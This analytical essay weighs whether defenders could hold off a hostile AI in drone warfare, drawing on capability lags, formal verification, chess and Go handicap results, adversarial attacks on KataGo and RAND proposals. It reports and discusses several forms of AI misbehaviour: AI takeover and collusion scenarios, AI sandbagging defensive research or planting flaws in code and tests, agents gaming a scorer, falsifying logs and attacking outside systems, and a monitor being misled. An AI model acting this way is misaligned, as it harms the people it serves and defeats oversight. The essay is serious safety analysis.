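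How far open models lag behind the frontier depends on what you test. In October Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, and in September it found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests. If so, a defender who picked a model by its public scores would be further behind than they thought.

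A lag can also help defenders if they have the better model. The institute, known as AISI, describes the gap in hacking ability as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If a hostile AI were ahead, the attacker would benefit from the lag instead.

How much a lead of a few months in AI matters can vary from almost nothing to almost everything. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results from the foundation that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A side whose AI was eight months behind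 would have scored under 1% on this test.

#### Choosing experiments

Choosing which experiment to run next is more relevant to designing interceptors than solving puzzles is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

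The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half as much computing time to reach a comparable score. Because there were so few tasks, the true figure could be from about 1.2 to 4.4. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, up from every 14 months before that.

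If this trend held, an AI six months behind would need four times as long for its experiments. In the 180-day example, suppose the attacker's AI gets the tenfold speedup and the defenders' AI is a quarter as fast. The attacker would then need 99 days for new hardware and the defenders 126. For new software, the attacker would need 10 days and the defenders 37, a much more serious gap. Buying four times as many chips wouldn't necessarily close it, because the experiments ran one after another, each building on earlier results.

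Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the final result, regardless of how quickly a model reached it, and this finding is more reassuring. Scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, an AI six months behind would produce a result about three quarters as good as the leader's. A lag of this size therefore seems to reduce speed more than quality, which defenders can tolerate more easily when both sides are waiting for factories.

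#### From test scores to weapons

It would be a mistake to plug these numbers into a war plan, and my fourfold figure above is only an illustration.

The tasks in TasteVal give a quick, accurate score, usually within ten minutes. A weapon designer can't get such a score for an interceptor that has to beat a drone no one has seen. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with only four tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck, and one of them, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check. If a model designing weapons made the same mistake, a design could go into production because of one lucky hit.

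Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. That may be enough for a lot of drone warfare, where a breakthrough can be as simple as taping a phone modem to a wing or adding more antennas. But Kokotajlo's main fear is a strategy that nobody else has thought of, and a test that can be won with known methods is weak evidence of which AI would find one.

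Even a perfect measure of research ability would miss most of what improved Russia's drones. CSIS attributes the Geran drone's progress to a cycle, often relying on 3D-printed parts and Chinese consumer electronics, in which engineers try something in combat, mass-produce what works and quickly discard the rest. An army with a better AI could easily adapt more slowly than one with a worse AI if it had no spare factories or no way to get reports from the front to its engineers.

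### Preparing for weapons nobody has seen

Defenders could do more of the slow work in advance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a proposal published by RAND, recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI, whoever gets there first. The plan includes making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing the means to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons even as those weapons change rapidly. It addresses rival countries, but a hostile AI would pose the same problem in a worse form.

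Drone defenders could do this by stockpiling standard interceptor bodies with replaceable sensors, radios and warheads. A new threat might then require only a new sensor. If the sensor took 15 days to build and 10 to deliver, the total in the earlier example would fall from 99 days to 34. Without the stockpile, even a perfect AI designer would need 90 days.

Russia quickly improved the Geran for years in much the same way, by changing the parts and keeping the airframe. Its trouble with the jet engine shows the method's limit. If the attacker's next drone is faster than the stockpiled interceptors, a new sensor won't help, and the defenders are back to the 99-day timeline.

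## Whether a weaker or narrower AI with more resources could hold off a stronger one

Defenders whose AI is slower at designing weapons may have far more factories, soldiers and computers than the attacker. Evidence from games suggests that extra resources can make up for less skill, but only if the advantage is big enough and the weaker side has time to use it. In chess, a superhuman program can start without a rook and still beat most masters. But some superhuman programs have weaknesses that much weaker opponents can exploit, and researchers who tried to fix the best-known one failed.

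### Whether defenders need the attacker's abilities

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that to hold off a hostile AI indefinitely, the defenders' AI would need "broadly speaking all the capabilities" of the attacker. It could be somewhat worse at hacking, for example, but it couldn't lack hacking skills altogether. The post concludes that people can't build weak AI to defend against strong AI, though its author admits that the thesis isn't well argued for and may be too strong.

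One reason for the thesis is that attack and defense require the same knowledge. An AI trying to smuggle drones into a city has to know where the radars are, which trucks the police search and how quickly troops respond, and an AI trying to stop it has to know the same things. Defenders also have to search for the same weaknesses as attackers, because an attack that reveals a weakness might destroy them. Even a very unequal war includes small fights between similar groups of soldiers, who need similar skills.

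The post's examples are security services, which need people who can shoot as well as terrorists, and malicious hackers, who can become good security experts. These show that an attacker's skills are useful to defenders, but not that defenders always need them. A good lock, for instance, keeps out burglars who know far more about burglary than the homeowner does.

The post allows for an exception of this kind, because one general countermeasure can sometimes block a whole class of attacks, even if the defender doesn't understand each attack. Its example is software with a mathematical proof that certain flaws can't occur. Defense otherwise seems much harder than attack, since a defender has to rule out every weakness and an attacker has to find only one. If every kind of attack had such a countermeasure, a narrow AI that was good only at building them might be enough. Christiano's strategy-stealing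 assumption doesn't help here, because it takes for granted that the defenders can do whatever the attacker can.

### Proofs that hold against any attacker

Proving that a program is safe, or formal verification, works roughly like this:

1. Someone writes an exact statement of what the program must never do, such as reading memory that doesn't belong to it.
2. An AI or a person writes a proof that the program obeys the statement for every permitted input.
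3. A small program called a proof checker goes through the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow.
4. If the checker rejects the proof, the AI tries again, or fixes the program if the proof failed because of a real bug.

The third step makes an unreliable AI useful. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. The checker is short and verified, so sneaking a bad proof past it is almost impossible. Defenders therefore don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or understand how it did so. They have no such check for an AI's advice about where to put their air defenses.

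Until recently this took too much work for most software, but AI can now do much of the proof writing. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, an article from a formal verification company, notes that AI has helped solve several long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and has turned prize-winning modern proofs into a form computers can check. The company expects the same skill to make software proofs much faster and cheaper, so that security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw.

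Such proofs fit the exception well, because even a superintelligence can't find a memory error in a program that has none. In the earlier example with 20 weak points, the defenders needed about a 99.95% chance of closing each one to keep the chance of a breach to 1%. A proof can close every flaw of one kind at once. Galois has an interest in promoting its field, but its argument is sound for flaws that a proof can cover.

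However, a proof covers only the flaws and inputs named in the original statement, and it can't stop an attacker from persuading an employee to hand over a password. The skills of writing proofs and hacking may also overlap more than the exception suggests. When a proof fails because of a real bug, the AI has found a weakness that a hacker might be able to use.

People can also prove the wrong thing. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a team using Claude to verify the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. The work took one to two times as long as writing the paper about it and found a bug. But a mistake in the trusted base, the definitions and assumptions that the checker accepts without proof, made one theorem weaker than the team intended. A checker can't catch such a mistake, because the proof is correct. A superhuman attacker would look for flaws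 in the assumptions instead of the proof.

### Nets, bunkers and twenty workshops

A barrier is probably the closest physical counterpart to a proof. Simple geometry guarantees that a net with a 5-centimeter mesh stops any rigid drone wider than 5 centimeters, however clever the software flying it, as long as the net stays whole. But the attacker could use one drone to blow a hole for the next, set the net on fire, or build a drone 4 centimeters wide. Bunkers depend on similar assumptions about how strong the concrete is and how long the people inside can go without coming out.

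Engineers can test these assumptions, but they can't prove them, and some are nearly impossible to test. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers exploding nuclear weapons in space to disable a hostile AI's computers with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). The basic physics is well known. A pulse at full strength would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, and a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field tenfold. But so much depends on each device's shielding, position and built-in protection that Vermeer calls the real effect "likely unknowable without triggering an actual HEMP to test it." Defenders who shielded their own computers would have the same trouble knowing whether the shielding worked.

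Dispersal makes a total loss less likely, though it doesn't stop any particular attack. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of destroying any building it targets. If the defenders make all their interceptors in one factory, they have an 80% chance of losing the whole supply. If they split the factory into 20 workshops and the attacker strikes every one, they still lose 80% of their production on average, but the chance of losing all of it falls to 0.8^20, or about 1%.

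This works even if the defenders don't know how the attacker destroys a building, but only if the 20 attacks succeed or fail independently. If all the workshops use the same power station or motor supplier, one successful strike can shut them all down, and a superhuman attacker would be good at finding such connections.

### A rook for a grandmaster

Chess offers a cleaner test of skill against resources, because both can be measured. Players have an Elo rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result. A player with rating *R* who faces an opponent with rating *S* should score on average

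*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *R*)/400))

points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. The formula also works backward. In November 2025, 17 players at a club in Jerusalem played 31 slow games against a version of the superhuman program Leela Chess Zero that started without a rook. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, which is 22 points out of 31, or 71%. The players' average rating was 2166, and a player needs a rating of about 2321 to score 71% against them. Even without a rook, then, Leela played like a fairly strong master, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

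Leela has also played with various handicaps against grandmasters, who usually have ratings of at least 2500. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead against Leela when it gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights.

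| Leela starts without | Opponent | Opponent's time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly the same | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Rook | Jerusalem players | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
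| Two knights | Jerusalem players | The same | Leela won 1, drew 3, lost 1 |
| Queen (opponent lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20–14 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Very little (bullet chess) | Drawn |

Xiong was the only player to win the queen-for-knight prize. Several other grandmasters tried and didn't come close.

The humans' thinking time made a large difference. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2909 in fast games against top grandmasters, but only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, although it moved quickly in both. The two groups of opponents were very different, so the exact gap is uncertain. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela performed at 2417. But Leela wins by creating complicated positions in which people make mistakes, and they make fewer when they have time to think. In the Jerusalem rook games, no human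 won with an accuracy score below 97%. Defenders with twice as many interceptors but only seconds to use them are like a blitz player with an extra rook, who has little time to avoid mistakes.

These figures may also overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of public games with many handicaps, points out that people who keep winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting, and that people copy Leela's fast pace even when they don't have to. The Jerusalem event avoided some of these problems by using a fixed schedule and paying prizes for wins and draws.

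#### How large the advantage is

An extra queen is a modest advantage by the standards of war. Chess textbooks count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so each side starts with 39 points, excluding the king. If one player starts without a rook, the other has 15% more points (39 against 34), and if one starts without a queen, the other has 30% more. These points are a crude measure of value at the start of a game, but the advantage is far smaller than in Christiano's example, where humans begin with 99 times the attacker's resources.

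Larger material advantages quickly become too much for Leela. One commenter on the analysis, who had played only about 15 normal chess games, took about nine attempts to beat Leela when it started without its knights and bishops. That gives the human 44% more material by standard piece values. Leela's skill makes up for about a rook against a master with plenty of time, but it doesn't always make up for two knights and two bishops against someone who barely plays.

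The commenter's method was to trade pieces. If a player with 39 points faces one with 30 and each loses 20, the score is 19 to 10, and the first player's advantage has grown from 30% to 90%. The player with fewer pieces also has fewer possible moves, which makes skill count for less. Defenders against drones could make a similar trade, for example by grounding all civilian aircraft. They would give up a lot of useful flights, but the attacker could no longer hide its drones among them.

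A human with a fairly small advantage has beaten a superhuman program at Go. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against the program KataGo with a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points. He lost the first game badly. In the second, he used a long opening sequence to fill much of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5 points. Shin also had an advantage in time, with five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't think during his turns.

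In all of these matches, the side with more resources was human, but the defenders in a drone war could use AI. An ordinary chess program with an extra queen would almost certainly beat Leela, because it wouldn't get tired or overlook a simple threat. The chess results therefore understate how well a weaker AI with more resources would do. They would be less misleading if the weaker AI made consistent mistakes that an opponent could learn to exploit.

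### A bad player that beats KataGo

Superhuman Go programs have such habits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. When planning its moves, it used the copy it was playing against to predict the replies.

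The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, and the researchers blocked that trick with a simple rule. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 97% of its games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than any human. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker plays Go so badly otherwise that it loses to amateurs.

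A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Shin beat a better player with a head start of only two stones. KataGo had nine and was better than the expert, but it still lost because of its blind spot.

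#### Three failed repairs

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix the flaw. The first, which KataGo's developer had already started, was to add examples of the ring trick to KataGo's training. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but the researchers trained a new attacker that used a bigger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version. KataGo had ample computation in these games, examining about 65,000 positions per move.

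The second repair consisted of nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The final KataGo did well against all earlier attackers but lost 42% of its games to the last one, again at about 65,000 positions per move. The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer. The new program lost 78% of its games at the same setting.

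The repairs did make attacks take more computing. One newly trained attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round KataGo when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined eight times as many. Finding the attacks in the nine rounds also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, but an attacker needs only one trick that the defender hasn't practiced against.

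KataGo's developer explained in the discussion under *Beyond the Board* that the program learns mostly by playing against itself, and that rings rarely come up in those games. There are also a huge number of ring positions, which differ in the size of the ring, what is inside it and how the surrounding stones are arranged. An attacker finds one that works and keeps using it, so fixing that one leaves many others, even though they all look like much the same problem to a human.

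Nobody seems to have published a complete fix since. KataGo has added support for transformers, but the 2024 experiment suggests this won't be enough by itself to remove the flaw. Shin won in 2026 with a head start and careful play, so his wins don't show that the flaw remains.

#### Who would exploit whom

Defenders might hope to beat a superhuman attacker with a narrow program that finds its blind spot. To train that program, they would need a copy of the attacker to play against millions of times. If the attacker had escaped from an AI company, the company might still have a copy. But a general superhuman AI would presumably change its tactics after losing to the same trick a hundred times, which KataGo couldn't do.

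The attacker would probably find it easier to exploit the defenders. It could capture a turret or an interceptor, copy the software, and practice against it in secret. Researchers have fooled drone detectors in a similar way, with specially designed signals. The defenders' software would usually stay the same until the next update, like the frozen copy of KataGo. Narrow aiming software may also not be able to detect that an attack makes no sense.

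Buying software from several suppliers might not help much. People have used the ring trick to beat at least five other Go programs, probably because all of them learned in a similar way. People find the trick easy to counter once they know about it, so a human who watches the guns and can override them is a better safeguard against this kind of mistake, though a slower one.

### Programs that hunt the attacker

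Defenders could send narrow programs to attack the AI that controls the drones, instead of waiting for the drones to arrive. Vermeer considers two kinds of program for use against a hostile AI that has already spread across computers around the world.

The first is "digital vermin," an idea from RAND's Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto the computers running the hostile AI and use up processing power on pointless calculations. If the AI could run ten million copies of itself and the vermin took 90% of the power, it would be down to a million copies and would plan less well. The vermin wouldn't need to be good at strategy, but they would have to break into computers and keep changing so that the AI couldn't delete them. They could also slow down any hospital or power company that used the same machines. A built-in off switch would help limit that harm, but the hostile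 AI might find the switch first and use it to shut the vermin down.

The second kind is a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete copies of the hostile AI. It might need so much independence that people could no longer control it, but restrictions that kept it under control might also make it too weak to win. Vermeer thinks more computing power could make up for the restrictions. Defenders could give their AI whole data centers, while the hostile one would have to steal computers one by one.

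This is the closest that RAND's paper comes to arguing that resources can beat skill, and that argument depends on who owns the data centers. In AI 2027, the attacker already runs on its developer's computers with permission, so the defenders wouldn't have this advantage. Vermeer also assumes that defenders could build effective hacking tools, since the hostile AI would already be able to hack well. If the defenders' AI were six months behind, they might not be able to build such tools.

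Vermeer calls both ideas highly speculative and says their effect on a sophisticated AI is uncertain. He still thinks they are more likely to work than the paper's other two options, the electromagnetic pulse and shutting down the internet. He concludes that preventing such a crisis is of the utmost importance. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data center, which would probably be better if the defenders knew where the attacker was. Neither program would stop autonomous drones that were already in the air.

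### Hidden moves and only one game

Extra interceptors may help defenders less than an extra queen helps a chess player, because the player can always see where to use the queen, while the interceptors may be in the wrong city. Skill still matters when information is hidden, as in poker, where programs have beaten professionals.

Leela also can't invent a new piece halfway through the game, whereas an attacker might invent a new weapon. This is the main reason not to conclude from chess that defenders would be safe with an advantage of 50% or even 500%. Unlike chess players, though, the defenders can build more weapons during the fight.

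Several of the humans who beat these programs lost to them first. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, Shin lost his first game badly, and the near-beginner needed about nine attempts to win. Defenders may not survive a first defeat to learn from it. They can practice in simulations against their own AI, but KataGo played millions of games against itself without learning to protect its rings.

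## Whether defenders would have an AI they could trust and use

Practicing against their own AI helps defenders only if that AI is on their side. It could be misaligned too, or it could deliberately do defensive research badly. Even a loyal AI wouldn't help if someone had hacked it or the government had banned it. Several incidents in 2026 make it doubtful that defenders could count on a reliable AI when they needed one, though nothing that happened that year shows an AI plotting against humanity.

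### Five companies with the same flaw

Demski doubts that having several AI companies would protect against misalignment by giving one a chance to succeed where the others fail. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he argued that even hundreds of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. He added that contaminated training data has already made one AI act like another.

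Suppose five companies each have a 50% chance of building a misaligned AI. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the standard training method misaligns every AI, and that otherwise each company independently has a one-in-six chance of failing. Each company still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all five fail is now about 40%.

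I made these numbers up, but the problem is the same as with sensors that share a weakness. A sixth company using the standard method would barely help, but one using a very different method would help much more. That company might also be further behind, because the leaders tend to copy whatever works best.

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the classic fear is of an AI that covertly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. An AI that misbehaves only in certain situations sounds less dangerous, but the danger grows if many copies misbehave together. If a thousand guns run the same software and it misreads one unusual situation, an attacker that can create that situation can disable them all.

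Defenders also need to know which AI is loyal. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, thinks it matters more whether people can evaluate alignment in 2028 than whether they can build an aligned AI as capable as a human. A hostile AI would have to stop people from learning how to evaluate alignment. Lifland thinks a superintelligence could probably do that, but that it might be difficult for an AI only somewhat better than people.

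### Whether misaligned AIs would stick together

Even if every AI is misaligned, their goals may conflict, and humans could try to take advantage of this. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a proposal to have one superintelligence supervise another, in the hope that they would have no reason to conspire. The post argues that they would conspire anyway, and Finnveden also expects this.

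A commenter called GideonF wasn't convinced. If three AIs take over and share everything equally, each gets a third. An AI could do much better by helping humans defeat the other two in exchange for 80% of all future resources. If the joint takeover has a 90% chance of success, each AI's share is worth 30% on average, so the humans' offer is better as long as the AI thinks they are more than 37.5% likely to honor it.

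But giving up 80% would be a terrible deal. Davidson's suggestion that some AIs would settle for much less applies only to AIs that gain little from having more once they have a lot. An AI that wants as much as possible has no reason to accept 1% when it expects 30% from a takeover.

Ruthenis's objection, that humans couldn't enforce the deal, is more serious. Once its rivals were gone, the AI that had won the war for the humans would be the strongest power left, and it could take the other 20%. Humans might ask it for tools to check that it was keeping its word, but Ruthenis expects it to sabotage the tools. Ruthenis thinks even a mathematical proof wouldn't help, because the AI could exploit a bug in the proof checker or a mistake in how people understood the tool.

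AIs would have a similar problem trusting each other. Finnveden thinks they would try to solve it by making sure each kept some bargaining power after the takeover. Humans could try the same thing with an AI, but they would probably need a government's help, because a few individuals can't give an AI lasting legal rights or weapons. In a drone war, the AI's bargaining power might be command of half the interceptors, and it would be reckless to give that to an AI known to be misaligned.

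Buying information from an AI, such as the location of a hidden drone factory, is much safer than allying with it, because soldiers can go and look, and they don't have to trust the AI's tools or give it any weapons. Other claims are harder to check. Finnveden thinks that once AIs are capable enough, people probably couldn't judge which of them are misaligned, because some facts would be out of reach and some arguments too complicated to follow. That would be a problem if one AI said another had hidden a flaw in the interceptors' software. Davidson answered that there might still be strong evidence that people can understand, such as signs that an AI tried to copy itself out of the company's computers. But he granted that a hostile AI might stick to plans that another AI would find very hard to expose.

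### Fifty ideas for defense

A hostile AI could also pretend to help. Demski pointed out that in AI 2027 the defensive technologies would come from AI, which could fail to produce a crucial one or produce a poor version of it. Kokotajlo imagined the AIs making a show of funding many defensive projects, except the ones that would stop them. Such a program might, for example, produce excellent radars but no cheap interceptor.

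Davidson thought this would be risky for the AI, because people might notice that it had missed something. He proposed a test:

1. The company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects.
2. Human experts separately write their own list of 50.
3. If the experts have a great idea that the AI missed, the company treats this as some evidence of misalignment.
4. The company trains the AI not to hold back, hoping that it will then stop holding back on other work too.

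Kokotajlo answered that he expects some employees to decide their AI is hostile but fail to persuade enough of their colleagues to act. He compared their trouble to that of judging OpenAI. Outside experts could list the ten best ways to stop an AI company's leaders from gaining unaccountable power, and OpenAI might well be doing none of them. Few people would conclude from this that the company was evil, because there is no consensus on what it should be doing.

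Finnveden objected that a company has far more power over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI. He was imagining a company whose leaders trust the AI and worry about competitors, terrorists and China, while a few junior employees have doubts. Davidson admitted that the company probably wouldn't make the effort his test requires, and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

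Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone in charge would be suspicious enough to check. A company that did check could make the result easier to interpret by first comparing lists from two honest teams of human experts, since those would differ too. If two human teams usually have 25 ideas in common, and the AI has only five in common with either, someone should find out why, though the AI might just have better ideas. The test can't catch an AI that withholds an idea no human would have had.

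Drone defense is easier to test than corporate governance because people can fire at practice targets. If a hidden flaw causes an unmistakable malfunction in 1% of shots, 300 test shots have a 95% chance of revealing it. But an AI that knew what the attacker's drones would look like could plant a flaw that only those drones trigger, and no number of test shots at ordinary targets would reveal it.

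### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, an independent AI evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They were trying to fool the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

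The attack is some evidence that AIs wouldn't keep each other honest. But it is weak evidence that AIs with conflicting goals would cooperate, because the agents all came from one company and had much the same goals.

It isn't evidence of a plot against humanity either. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did look for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer, but the same tricks could mislead a person reading the records. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and METR calls those agents "often-unreliable." Defenders checking their AI's work for sabotage would face the same difficulty.

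Anthropic reported in September 2026 on four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of it with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, a research model identified its target as real and stopped, but in most reruns it continued.

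An air defense AI with the same habits could be dangerous without being hostile. Because its task is to shoot down intruders, it might explain away signs that an aircraft is friendly. It might also decide that a real attack is an exercise. It would be especially dangerous if commanders trusted it because it had never seemed disloyal.

Anthropic found no evidence that the models coordinated with other agents, had goals beyond their tasks, or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own products, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Its tests before release hadn't shown misalignment this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

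There are some signs of progress. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also says its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behavior. But 30% is still far too high for a system that controls weapons.

Testing AIs one at a time may also miss problems that appear only in groups. In separate research, Anthropic found that agents trained to behave well individually can still misbehave as a team. A hundred guns that share information could behave in ways nobody saw when testing one gun.

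None of these models is known to have had the goal of hurting people. But a capable AI with that goal would have good reason to behave well until it could win, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

### Losing a loyal AI

Even if the defenders had a loyal AI, an attacker could hack it. According to Greenblatt, agents also compromised OpenAI's infrastructure in the 2026 incident. A superhuman attacker might do the same to the company that supplies the defenders' AI and alter the model before the defenders receive it. Defenders can use a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, to check that nobody has changed their copy since the supplier approved it, but this wouldn't detect changes made before the approval.

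Defenders can also lose access to an AI over a contract dispute. Anthropic's terms prohibited the American military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused in late February, and within days Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

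Anthropic argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's own findings about Mythos 5 support this claim. The Pentagon worried that a supplier able to change a model could disable it during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch."

On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, two votes to one. The majority noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the military can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber." This is a reasonable concern about any supplier, whether or not it justified the ban. The military could run a frozen copy on its own computers, where the supplier couldn't switch it off, but the copy would fall further behind an attacker that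 kept improving.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued that the law targets deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. In August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, had already struck down a parallel designation under a different law. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no "articulable basis" for thinking the company would sabotage its model, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

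On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear it, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

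The military still had access to AI after the ban, as OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. It also isn't clear that Anthropic's terms would rule out a gun that fires only at unmanned drones. But with fewer suppliers, one flaw is more likely to affect all the AI the military uses. A government under attack could lift the ban in a day, but it would need longer to reinstall the software, test it and retrain the people who use it.

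Allies have even less control over American AI. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after the U.S. government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to a Reuters report quoted by West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026). A European air defense that relied on these models over the internet would have lost them too. Allies could avoid this by running open-weight models on their own computers, but those models would be some months behind the most advanced ones.

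Distrust between rival countries could have the same effect as a ban. Kokotajlo says American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese company's AI to help them check what their own AI was telling them, and he doesn't think they should. But a loyal Chinese AI might be the best defense available in a war against a hostile American one.

### Narrow AI written by general AI

Narrow AI avoids many of these problems. Software that finds a drone in a camera image and predicts its path has no aims of its own, so it can't betray the defenders or make a deal with the attacker. It can also run on a computer inside the gun, where a supplier can't switch it off remotely. Such software can do much of the tracking and aiming, though it can't plan strategy as well as a superhuman attacker.

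The main difficulty is who writes the turret's software. If Lange is right, many interceptor suppliers already rely on general AI to write it. A misaligned AI could hide a flaw in the code that makes the turret work against its owners, even though the turret itself has no aims. If the AI also writes the tests, it could make sure that they don't find the flaw.

A hostile AI can't have planted sabotage in software that people finished before it existed, although it could later find ordinary bugs there. Guns like the Phalanx worked automatically long before general AI, so defenders don't need general AI for every part of the job. They should keep copies of software that worked well in tests and combat, but the attacker will change its drones, and old software may not recognize the new ones.

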